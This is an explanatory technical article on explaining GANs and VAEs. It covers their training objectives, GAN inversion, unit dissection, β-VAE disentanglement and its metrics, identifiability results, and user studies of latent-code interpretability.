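# Explainability of generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders

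## How GANs and VAEs generate, and what there is to explain

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new items of the same kind, such as photographs of people who don't exist, recordings, or rows of a patient register. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs) are two kinds of generative model built from neural networks. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE, and *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN six months later.

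GANs and VAEs both generate an output in one pass from a short list of random numbers called the latent code. Each number in the code is a latent coordinate, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. In the basic versions of both models, nobody chooses in advance what a coordinate will represent. Any meaning it has comes from training, and much of the work on explaining these models is finding that meaning.

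### The GAN: generator and discriminator

Training a GAN takes two networks. The generator, G, turns a random latent code z into an output G(z). The discriminator, D, receives an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data and not from G. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Their objective is a single expression that training pushes in opposite directions:

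min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real examples x in the first term and over random latent codes z in the second. The sum is large when the discriminator D gives real images values near 1 and generated images values near 0, so training adjusts D to raise the sum. Training adjusts the generator G to lower the sum, which affects only the second term because G does not appear in the first.

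A discriminator that gives every real image 0.9 and every generated one 0.1 scores ln 0.9 + ln 0.9, or −0.21. One that cannot distinguish them gives every image 0.5 and scores −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that −1.39 is the lowest value any generator can reach against the best possible discriminator, and that a generator reaches it only by exactly reproducing the distribution of the training data. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so it does not guarantee this result for real networks.

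In practice the two networks take turns, one update each. Early in training the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, so the second term gives the generator only a small gradient. At D(G(z)) = 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) is about 1 in size, while the slope of log D is 100. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which moves it in the same direction but with a much larger gradient.

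A GAN's discriminator is used only in training and plays no part in sampling (Chen, 2026, *How Generative Models Generate*). Explaining how a GAN draws a picture therefore means explaining the generator. The generator can produce samples, but it contains no formula for how probable a given photograph is, which a statistician would want from a model of data.

### The VAE: encoder and decoder

A VAE also has two networks, but they cooperate. The encoder receives a real example x and returns two numbers for every latent coordinate, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A random draw from that normal distribution gives the latent code. The decoder does the generator's job and turns the code back into an image (strictly, into a probability distribution over images, of which people usually look at the mean). Training adjusts both networks to maximise

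E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z | x) is the distribution that the encoder returns for x, and p(z) is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log probability of x under the model, so a VAE does offer an estimate, if an indirect one, of how probable a given photograph is.

The first part is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder can rebuild x from its code, and with a common choice of decoder it amounts to the squared error between the original and the rebuilt image. The second part, the KL term, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It penalises codes for departing from the standard normal. Kingma and Welling gave a closed formula for it, which adds up over the coordinates:

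½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

For example, a VAE with two latent coordinates might encode a photograph of a face with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2 for coordinate A, and μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.95 for coordinate B. The KL penalty is ½(2.25 + 0.04 − 1 + 3.22), or about 2.25, for A and ½(0.01 + 0.9025 − 1 + 0.1026), or about 0.008, for B. Nearly all of the penalty comes from A because its distribution is narrow and off centre, and so gives the decoder definite information about this face. B is almost pure noise. If the encoder treats B like this for every photograph, B carries almost no information, and a traversal of B (changing that coordinate step by step while holding the other fixed, and watching the output) will barely change the picture.

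Greater precision also increases the KL term. Shrinking σ for coordinate A from 0.2 to 0.02 would raise that coordinate's KL term from 2.25 to about 4.54, so training favors the smaller σ only if the reconstruction improves by more than this increase. The KL term can also have too much influence. Chen points out that an encoder that returns the standard normal for every image may leave little information in the code. A later variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the KL term by a constant to adjust its weight relative to reconstruction.

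The KL term is included because of how a VAE generates new images after training. The model draws a code from the standard normal and passes it to the decoder, without using the encoder. Without the KL penalty, the codes of the training images could lie anywhere in the latent space, and a random draw would often land in a region where the decoder had not been trained.

### Getting a real photograph into the latent space

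The most useful difference between the two models for explanation is that a VAE has an encoder, which immediately turns a real photograph into a latent code. One can then change a coordinate of that code and see how the photograph changes. Most GANs have no encoder, so finding a latent code for a real photograph requires a search.

That search is GAN inversion. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, define it as finding the latent code z that minimises ℓ(G(z), x), where x is the photograph and ℓ measures how different two images are. Some methods train an encoder for an already trained generator. These are fast, but on faces they sometimes lose details or even the person's identity. Others optimise z separately for each photograph, which reproduces it better but takes much longer. Hybrids start from an encoder's guess and then refine it. The search is not guaranteed to succeed,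 because the error surface has many local minima. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, found much the same trade-off between fidelity and speed, and that editability also competes with both.

An explanation obtained through GAN inversion applies to the reconstruction, which may differ from the original image. If the reconstructed face looks like a different person, what we learn by editing its code is about that other person. A VAE's encoder is also only an approximation, and its reconstructions lose detail too, but its encoder and decoder are trained together from the start.

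### Where the models are in use

GANs and VAEs no longer lead image generation. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, places GANs behind the frontier but still relevant to industry because they generate in one step and allow fine control through the latent code. Adversarial training, the method used to train GANs, is also used to speed up diffusion models, which are slow because they turn noise into an image over many small steps. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists a series of systems that use it to cut the steps to one or a few, including one that generates video in real time. Many text-to-image systems compress images with an autoencoder descended from the VAE.

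Physicists use both models at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that the ALICE experiment uses a GAN in production to simulate certain electrons and positrons, with a tenfold gain in speed. The CMS experiment has a VAE in its trigger, the electronics that decide within a few microseconds which collisions to keep. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that this VAE and a second algorithm selected more than four billion collision events in 2024. The ATLAS experiment trains a VAE with a discriminator for its trigger, then keeps only the encoder. These triggers score how unusual a collision is and don't generate anything for a person to look at. A collision that the whole trigger system rejects is permanently lost.

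In medicine the output is more often a table. Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, reviewed 37 studies that generated artificial patient records, mostly to enlarge small datasets. GANs were the most common method, and VAEs were among the others. In 34 of the 37 studies the researchers validated their results only internally, so knowing what such a model has got wrong matters in practice.

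### Why a picture is harder to explain than a label

Most tools for explaining neural networks grew up around classifiers, which take an image and return a label. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, argues that generators pose a harder problem, partly because of the sheer size of what they return. A yes-or-no classifier returns one bit, and even a classifier with millions of categories returns no more than a few dozen. A generated text or image typically contains thousands to millions of bits. A label is one decision, and one can ask why the network made it. For a generated kitchen one can ask why there is a window, why it is on the left, why the light is yellow and why the stove has three legs. Schneider concludes that nobody can take in the reasons for every detail, so an explanation has to select. (The survey also names the size and diversity of training data as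 an obstacle, which is a separate claim.)

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.6 million bits uncompressed, but neighbouring pixels mostly repeat one another. If a GAN computes the image from a latent code of 512 numbers, at 32 bits each, about 16,000 bits determine the whole image. Each image therefore still raises many questions, but far fewer than a million of them are independent.

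Generators also differ from classifiers in their input. When a classifier's input is a photograph, a heat map over it is readable because a person can see that the highlighted patch is an ear. A generator's input is a list of numbers, so learning that coordinate 37 mattered most explains nothing until someone finds out what that coordinate does.

In a plain GAN, all the randomness is in the latent code, so the same code always produces the same picture. This makes a plain GAN convenient for experiments. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a University of Jyväskylä systematic review of 63 articles, notes that generative models are random, so the same input can lead to different outputs. This is true of many large systems but applies much less to GANs and VAEs.

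### Four questions

"Why did the model produce this?" can mean several things, and evidence that settles one of them may be worthless for another. Research on GANs and VAEs has addressed four questions:

1. What does an inner part of the model represent?
2. What does that part cause in the output?
3. What can the model not produce?
4. Which training examples are responsible for an output?

*Explainable Generative AI* similarly divides explanations into those of outputs, the latent space and data sources, but it has no separate category for what a model never generates.

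Researchers usually identify what part of a model represents by finding what its activity correlates with. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared the area of an image where a unit was active with the area where a separate network recognised some object. A unit is a single channel of an inner layer of the generator, with its own map of activations over the image. In a GAN trained on dining rooms, one unit matched tables with a score of 0.34, meaning that the overlap was about a third of the total area the unit and the table covered together.

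The correlation does not show that this unit produces tables. The generator computes all its internal values from the same latent code, so a code that leads to a table will also tend to activate whatever produces chairs, a lamp and a shadow on the floor. A unit's activation can correlate closely with tables because the unit contributes to the shadow, or because it responds to something that also produces the table, even though later layers do not use the unit's output.

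A unit whose activity correlates with an object does not necessarily cause the generator to draw it. To test for cause, Bau and colleagues intervened, which means they set inner values by hand. They forced a set of units to zero, ran the rest of the generator and measured how much of the object was left. They then forced the same units to a fixed high value and measured again. The difference between the two measurements, averaged over many images and positions, is the average causal effect. For a GAN trained on church photographs, they ranked units twice, once by overlap with trees and once by causal effect on trees, and compared how much of the trees disappeared as they switched off more units from each ranking.

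Interventions can also mislead. Objects tend to depend on several units at once, so a unit may contribute to an object even if switching it off changes nothing. Forcing many of a layer's units to zero may also put the layer in a state that never arises in normal use, and the damage to the image would then be weak evidence of how the network usually works.

The same distinction applies to the latent code of a VAE. If the encoder gives older faces higher values on some coordinate, that shows only a correlation. Finding out whether the coordinate makes a face older requires intervening on it with a traversal, which varies the coordinate and decodes the results.

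Even a large sample of a model's outputs does not show what the model cannot produce. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario", now better known as mode collapse, in which the generator maps too many latent codes to the same output and loses the variety of the data. One way to look for gaps is inversion, which starts from a real image and searches for a latent code that reproduces it. Creswell and Bharath (2018) used inversion in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* to identify which attributes of a dataset a trained GAN can model. But a bad reconstruction can mean either that no latent code yields the image or that the search missed one that does.

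An output can also be explained by tracing it to the training data. Schneider expects the question of responsibility to come up in disputes over harm and copyright, where somebody has to establish whether the data, the training or the model was at fault. Data attribution estimates which training examples are responsible for an output. Goodfellow and colleagues made a rough check of this kind in the first GAN paper, printing generated images beside the nearest training example to show that the model had not memorised its data. But the nearest example is only the most similar one by some measure of distance. Whether the output would have been different without it is again a causal question, and answering it directly would require removing the example and retraining the model.

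## VAEs trained on drawn shapes: does each latent coordinate control one property?

Researchers test the latent codes of VAEs on very simple images drawn by a computer program, because the program uses a complete list of each image's properties to draw it. Nobody has such a list for a photograph, so a claim such as "this latent coordinate controls age" is hard to check.

The usual test set is dSprites, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) created for *β-VAE*. Each black-and-white image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a heart, an oval or a square in one of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Every combination occurs once, which makes 3 × 32 × 32 × 6 × 40 = 737,280 images. Another set, 3DShapes, adds colour and depth. *From Core to Detail* (2026) describes it as 480,000 images of a rendered scene with six properties: the floor's hue, the wall's hue,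 and the object's hue, size, shape and orientation.

The literature calls these true properties factors. The VAE receives only the images during training. Researchers then use the factors to measure disentanglement, the degree to which each latent coordinate controls only one factor.

### A clean traversal and a mixed one

Higgins and colleagues trained VAEs with ten latent coordinates on dSprites, then varied the coordinates one at a time. In a successful run, one coordinate moved the shape sideways, another moved it up and down, a third changed its size, and two more rotated it. The uninformative coordinates had a KL term close to zero.

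Even this run did not give each factor its own coordinate. Two coordinates encoded rotation, roughly as the sine and cosine of the angle, and none was devoted to shape. The meaning of the rotation coordinates also depended on the shape. They went through one cycle when a heart made a full turn but four when a square did, because a square looks the same after each quarter turn.

An ordinary VAE with the same architecture did much worse. One coordinate captured rotation, and each of the others mixed at least two factors. A traversal of a mixed coordinate might move the shape to the right and shrink it at the same time, so no short label describes that coordinate. On photographs of celebrities, the ordinary VAE had a coordinate that turned the head but also changed the person's expression and apparent gender.

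### How a heavier KL term switches coordinates off

The successful run differed from the ordinary VAE in one number, the constant β by which a β-VAE multiplies the KL term:

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The ordinary VAE has β = 1, and the successful run used β = 4.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear VAE, whose decoder models each pixel as a fixed weighted sum of the latent coordinates plus random noise. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) restates the known solution for β = 1 and shows that raising β amounts to assuming more noise. If the noise has variance s², a direction in which the data have variance λ gets a decoder weight of √(λ − βs²). When λ is smaller than βs², the weight is zero.

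Suppose s² = 1 and the data vary in four directions with variances 9, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 1, all four get a coordinate. At β = 4, the weights become √5, 1, 0 and 0, so only the first two directions keep one. For the direction with variance 3, a coordinate improves the reconstruction term by 1.0 and adds 0.55 of KL, so using it improves the objective at β = 1. At β = 4, the weighted KL would be 2.2, which is more than the reconstruction gain, so the encoder does better to return the standard normal for every image, which makes that coordinate's KL zero.

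*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in a real network, the encoder fills an unneeded coordinate with noise and the decoder's first layer learns a weight of zero for it, since the noise would otherwise damage the reconstruction. That weight applies to every image, so a coordinate tends to be either on or off for the whole dataset. This does little harm on dSprites, where every image has a position, a size and an angle. It is a bigger problem for data with more varied structure, where different images might need different coordinates. Lu and colleagues propose multiplying each coordinate by 1 − σ before it enters the decoder. A pure-noise coordinate has σ near 1, so this makes it roughly zero, and the decoder no longer needs to block it for every image.

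*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) likewise describes β as a restriction on how much the latent code can carry. Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement rose with β, then fell. If the code has room for fewer properties than the data contain, it has to combine several in one coordinate. High β also blurs the reconstructions, and the first factors lost are those that change few pixels. A β-VAE can therefore lose a small detail that matters a great deal to a person, such as a thin crack in an X-ray.

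Several later methods try to penalise mixing more selectively. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives the standard breakdown of the KL term, averaged over the dataset, into three parts: the information that the code carries about the image, how far each coordinate departs from the normal distribution, and the total correlation, which measures how far the coordinates depend on one another. β multiplies all three, so it also penalises information that the decoder needs.

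- FactorVAE, from *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), adds a penalty on the total correlation alone, which it estimates with an adversarially trained network.
- β-TC-VAE, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), puts extra weight on the same total correlation but estimates it directly from samples.
- DIP-VAE penalises the mismatch between the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and a distribution with independent coordinates.

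### Putting a number on disentanglement

To score their models, Higgins and colleagues picked pairs of images that shared one factor, such as size, and differed at random in the rest. They averaged the differences between the two images' codes over many pairs and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the result. On dSprites, the classifier was right 99.2% of the time with the β-VAE's codes, 61.6% with the ordinary VAE's, and 84.9% with those from principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method that finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most.

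The traversals showed rotation occupying two coordinates rather than one, despite the score of 99.2%. This split does not lower the score because the classifier can combine coordinates.

The mutual information gap (MIG), which *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement* introduced, is stricter about this. The mutual information I(z; v) is the number of bits by which knowing coordinate z reduces the uncertainty about factor v. The entropy H(v) is the uncertainty to begin with, which is 5 bits for 32 equally common positions. For each factor, one finds the two most informative coordinates and computes

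[I(best coordinate; v) − I(second-best coordinate; v)] / H(v)

MIG is the average of this fraction over all factors. It runs from 0 to 1. Here it is for an invented model that resembles the successful run on dSprites:

| Factor | Entropy (bits) | Best coordinate (bits) | Second-best (bits) | Gap ÷ entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 5.00 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Vertical position | 5.00 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
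| Size | 2.58 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Rotation | 5.32 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Shape | 1.58 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The average score is 0.41. Position and size score well. Rotation scores close to zero, even though the code contains a fair amount of information about it, because two coordinates share that information equally.

MIG compares coordinates for one factor at a time, so it can miss a coordinate that carries two factors. DCI disentanglement, a score by Eastwood and Williams, starts from the coordinate instead. One trains a predictor for each factor, using the latent code as input, and records how important each coordinate was for each prediction. For a single coordinate, one scales these importances so that they sum to 1 and computes

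1 − entropy of the scaled importances

with logarithms to the base of the number of factors. The final score averages this over the coordinates, giving more weight to the more important ones. With five factors, a coordinate that serves only rotation scores 1. One with 90% of its importance on size and 10% on position scores 0.80, and an even split between the two gives 0.57. Our invented model could therefore do well on rotation under DCI, since each of its two rotation coordinates does one job.

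Both scores describe what the encoder puts into the code, whereas later measures of causal effect strength are based on what happens when a coordinate is set by hand.

### Why images alone cannot settle the matter

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled code from images alone. If the true factors u are independent, infinitely many invertible transformations f turn them into new numbers with exactly the same joint distribution, even though each new number depends on every factor (∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

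Two factors are enough to see why. Let a be a shape's horizontal position and b its size, scaled so that both are independent standard normal numbers. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u = (a − b)/√2
v = (a + b)/√2

u and v each have variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, and for jointly normal numbers zero covariance means independence. So u and v are also independent standard normal numbers. On a scatter plot, the pairs (a, b) form a round cloud that looks the same after a rotation.

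If one decoder draws the right picture from a and b, a second can receive u and v, undo the rotation and then do exactly what the first does. Both produce the same images with the same probabilities. But in the second decoder, raising u by 1 while holding v fixed raises a by 0.71 and lowers b by 0.71, so the shape moves right and shrinks. Training uses only the images, so no amount of data can distinguish the two decoders.

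The problem also arises with distributions other than the normal. If the factors are uniformly distributed, one can transform each into a normal variable, rotate these variables together, and transform the results back into uniform ones.

Disentanglement may still be possible in practice. Locatello and colleagues stress that the theorem covers arbitrary models and data, and that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. The method then needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer certain solutions, and the preferred solution must be the right one for the data.

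### Twelve thousand models

To find out whether the existing methods had such a bias, Locatello and colleagues tested six of them: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TC-VAE, two versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which gradually lets more information into the code during training. They trained each method on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (a seed fixes random choices such as the starting weights), for a total of 12,600 models. The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it with added colour, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*, 3DShapes, and two sets of object images. All models had ten latent coordinates and the same convolutional architecture.

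On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A model with a badly chosen penalty and a good seed often scored higher than one with a well-chosen penalty and a bad seed. No method was consistently best.

That would matter less if one could train 50 models and keep the best. This is possible on dSprites because the factors are known, but a new dataset without labels requires some other sign of quality. Locatello and colleagues tried the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and the total correlation, and none tracked the disentanglement scores reliably. They also tried reusing good settings from a labelled dataset. These settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when the dataset and score stayed the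 same, 59.3% when only the dataset changed, and 54.9% when both changed, which is barely better than chance.

As intended, stronger penalties made the coordinates of codes sampled randomly from the encoder less dependent on one another. But people usually read the means μ, without the added noise, and the coordinates of the means generally became more dependent as the penalty grew. Only one version of DIP-VAE, which applies its penalty directly to the means, avoided this.

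The choice of score also adds uncertainty. MIG and DCI ranked models in much the same way, but a score called modularity ranked them differently. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, reports that scores sometimes differ on which models are disentangled. The study also found no reliable sign that disentangled codes let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. User tests would be needed to find out whether these codes help a person understand the model.

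Higgins and colleagues suggested choosing β by looking at the traversals when there are no labels. That may well work, but it relies on the viewer's judgment in place of labels. Printing the traversals of only the tidiest of fifty trained models shows that a tidy model is possible, but gives little information about the other forty-nine.

### Why it works at all: noise and principal components

The theorem does not explain why the latent coordinates of VAEs sometimes line up with the factors. A rotated code is just as good, and a standard normal prior does not favor the aligned one.

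Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, found the reason in a shortcut that nearly everyone uses, called a diagonal posterior. The encoder returns a separate σ for each coordinate, so the noise it adds to one coordinate is independent of the noise it adds to another. Plotted around the mean, this noise forms an ellipse whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Because the encoder can't tilt the ellipse, some rotations of the whole code give a lower training loss than others. If it could, rotating the code would leave the loss unchanged.

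Which ones? The noise passes through the decoder and spoils the reconstruction a little. Let cⱼ be the change in the image per unit step of coordinate j. For small noise the expected squared error it causes is

σ₁²‖c₁‖² + σ₂²‖c₂‖² + …

Shrinking any σ reduces the reconstruction error but raises the KL term. For the coordinates in use, fixing the KL term amounts to fixing the product of the σ². The error is then lowest when coordinates with a large effect on the image get little noise and the rest get more. With the best σ values, the remaining error depends only on the product of the lengths ‖cⱼ‖. Rotating the code changes these lengths, and their product is smallest when the cⱼ are perpendicular to one another.

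Rolínek and colleagues give an example with a three-pixel "image". A step in coordinate x changes the pixels by (4, −3, 5), and a step in y changes them by (1, 1, −1), so the squared lengths are 50 and 3. If the product of the two noise variances is fixed at 0.01, the smallest possible error is 2.45, reached when x has a variance of about 0.024 and y about 0.41. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5. Both coordinates then need precision, and the smallest possible error rises to 5.24. The rotated model can still represent the same images, but the VAE's training loss is worse.

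PCA also looks for perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. In a linear VAE, the diagonal posterior leads exactly to the principal components. In a deep VAE, something similar happens around each image. This happens "by accident" in the sense that people adopted the diagonal posterior to make the computation easy.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation on dSprites by letting the encoder tilt its noise away from the coordinate axes. Their score, an adaptation of MIG, fell from 0.33 for the β-VAE to 0.12 with tilted noise, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder, which has no noise or KL term. With tilted noise, the decoder's directions were also almost as poorly aligned with the coordinate axes as those of a randomly chosen decoder. Scores varied widely between runs (a spread of 0.15 on the β-VAE's 0.33), but the loss of alignment was clear.

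So the VAE does have an inductive bias towards directions that change many pixels by different amounts. Whether those directions match the factors depends on the data. Suppose two factors change the image in perpendicular directions, each with a squared length of 10. After a 45-degree rotation, the directions are still perpendicular and have the same lengths, so this mechanism does not favour the original factors over the rotated directions.

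Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*. They slightly altered each image in the standard datasets, keeping every factor intact but disturbing the convenient pattern of variance. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method not based on VAEs did as well as before. I think this is the most damaging result for anyone who hopes to interpret a β-VAE's coordinates, because a person would hardly notice the changes to the images.

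Allen later worked out the exact conditions for a decoder with independent coordinates. Each coordinate has to change the image in a direction perpendicular to the others, and the size of that change must not depend on the other coordinates' values. The diagonal posterior encourages both conditions only on average, and only in the parts of the latent space that the encoder's noise covers. That would explain why results vary with the random seed. It also suggests that raising β helps because the noise spreads wider, so the conditions apply over more of the space. In Allen's runs on dSprites, MIG broadly rose with β when the posterior was diagonal and showed no clear trend when it was not. Starting with β = 1 and lowering it to 0.001 during training gave sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement.

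### Assumptions and hints that remove the ambiguity

Penalising dependence between coordinates is not enough by itself. Simon and colleagues replaced the β-VAE's diagonal posterior with a normalising flow, a more flexible distribution built from a chain of invertible steps, and kept the rest of the training the same. Averaged over ten seeds, the scores were:

| Model | dSprites MIG | dSprites DCI | 3DShapes MIG | 3DShapes DCI |
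|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| FactorVAE | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE with flexible posterior | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The flexible posterior cut the MIG by more than half on both datasets. Even the best average MIG on dSprites is only 0.18, well below the 0.41 of the invented model above, although dSprites images are among the simplest available.

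Simon and colleagues also proved that, under two main assumptions, the true factors are identifiable, meaning that the data allow only one code apart from the order and scale of its coordinates. The first assumption is that the factors change the image in perpendicular directions, with a further technical condition on how they interact. The second is that every combination of factor values can occur, even if some are rare, so the factors need not be statistically independent. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is possible.

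This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the assumptions rule out the transformations that the theorem relies on. If position and size each run from 0 to 1, their possible combinations fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees produces a diamond, which fails the second assumption because an extreme value of one coordinate allows only one value of the other. The combinations of two normally distributed factors have no such corners, and the version of the proof for independent factors allows at most one normal factor.

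Even dSprites does not fit the proof's assumptions neatly. The proof requires factors that vary smoothly over an interval, but dSprites has three discrete shapes, and its rotation angles run in a circle. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) relaxes part of this requirement by proving identifiability for groups of coordinates, so that a factor may occupy more than one. This seems to suit rotation better.

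If the main problem is a wrong rotation, one might train without a special penalty and correct the rotation afterwards. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, did this by applying independent component analysis (ICA) to plain autoencoders. ICA searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible, and it works when the factors are not normally distributed. On 3DShapes, the score for how far each coordinate encodes a single factor rose from 0.34 to 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE. The average across four datasets was 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. The β-VAE was still better at keeping each factor in a single coordinate, and on photographs of a real robotics setup β-TC-VAE scored higher on both measures. Models for every method were selected using labels, so these are best-case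 results.

Nelson and colleagues also call a code statistically identifiable if retraining the model gives the same code again, and structurally identifiable if the code matches the true factors. The difference is important for an explanation because a coordinate that comes back in every run may still mix position with size.

Some structure emerges without labels or a VAE. *From Core to Detail* trained normalising flows that rank their coordinates by how much they contribute. On dSprites, contribution dropped sharply after the fifth coordinate in all four runs, matching the five true factors. PCA showed no such drop. However, finding the correct number of factors is easier than giving each factor its own coordinate.

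The more direct remedy is weak supervision, which means adding a little outside information. If two images differ only in size, one coordinate changes between them in a code made of position and size, but both u and v change in the rotated code. A method that selects codes in which few coordinates change can therefore reject the rotated one, which it could never do from single images. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) uses such pairs by swapping the part of their codes that represents the differing factor. After the swap, the first object's code should decode to the second object, and vice versa.

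Class labels can also make latent coordinates easier to interpret. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi, 2025) starts from a VAE variant in which each image activates its own subset of coordinates, and adds a penalty when images of the same class activate different subsets. With this penalty, boots, sandals and sneakers shared more active coordinates with one another than with other kinds of clothing. This shows which coordinates matter for a class, but each coordinate may still mix several properties.

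A drawing program can easily make pairs of images that differ in only one factor. Doing the same with photographs of faces would require finding two pictures of the same person that differ only in age, for example.

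## Tests of whether people can use a latent code

Computing a disentanglement score does not require a person to inspect the model, and even a perfect score does not show whether a person could work out what each latent coordinate does.

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, made a dataset that shows the problem well. It is called Sinelines, and each example is a curve of 64 points, the sum of a straight line and a sine wave:

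x(t) = slope · t + intercept + amplitude · sin(frequency · t + phase)

A generator with one coordinate for each of these five factors scores 1 on both MIG and DCI. But when the amplitude is zero, moving the frequency coordinate changes nothing, and at low frequencies a larger amplitude looks much like a steeper slope. Someone using these coordinates without labels might well conclude that the frequency coordinate has no effect. The scores don't reflect these problems because they depend only on which factor each coordinate carries information about.

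### Matching a target with sliders

Ross and colleagues asked people to reproduce a model's output by adjusting its latent code. The participant sees a target and a second output of the same model, which changes as they drag unlabelled sliders, one for each latent coordinate. The question ends when the two outputs match closely enough, but the participant may skip it after trying for 30 seconds (45 for handwritten digits). Because the model generated the target, some setting of the sliders always reproduces it.

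For dSprites, the mismatch between images x and x′ is

Σ|x − x′| / Σ(x + x′)

summed over all pixels, and it has to fall to 0.1. Take two white squares, each 20 pixels wide, with one shifted sideways by 2 pixels. They differ in 80 pixels and contain 800 white pixels between them, which gives exactly 0.1. So the participant has to place such a square within two pixels, with everything else right. The screen shows the current agreement as a percentage.

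Ross and colleagues expected that people could sometimes succeed without understanding the model, but that understanding would make them faster and more reliable. They recorded the share of questions solved, the time taken, how far the sliders moved and how difficult people rated the task on a scale from 1 to 7. They also measured error by adding up the squared difference between the two outputs over the whole attempt, so both bad guesses and slow progress increase it.

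### Results on shapes and curves

The first experiment compared three kinds of model, each with five coordinates. The "ground-truth" model uses the true factors as its coordinates. For Sinelines it is the formula above, and for dSprites it is a decoder that was given the true factors during training. A plain autoencoder is at the other extreme, and the third model is an ordinary VAE.

Ross and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. Thirty of them did the slider task, 15 on each dataset, with five questions per model. The averages were:

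| Dataset and model | DCI | MIG | Solved | Difficulty (1–7) | Seconds per question | Error (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 | 81 | 55.8 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 | 97 | 60.1 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 | 49 | 23.6 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 | 99 | 163.5 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 | 53 | 59.6 |
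| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 | 70 | 52.0 |

People solved far more questions with the ground-truth model than with the autoencoder, and this difference remained significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. The VAE ranked between them, but its rank is less certain because its differences from the other two models did not pass the corrected threshold.

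The share of questions people solved rises with the disentanglement scores, but the other measures track those scores less closely. On dSprites, people solved more than three times as many questions with the VAE as with the autoencoder, yet they found the task nearly as hard and their error was slightly larger. On Sinelines, they were faster with the VAE than with the ground truth, though that may be due to chance.

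The two VAEs have the same DCI of 0.40, but participants rated one at 6.2 for difficulty and the other at 4.1. The datasets don't seem to be the reason, because participants rated the two ground-truth models about equally. A small pilot, in which three graduate students thought aloud, suggests that difficulty depends on which factors a model mixes, a detail lost in DCI's averaging. The dSprites VAE had two coordinates that moved the shape diagonally, which confused the student who used it. The Sinelines VAE kept slope and vertical position separate and mixed only the properties of the wave.

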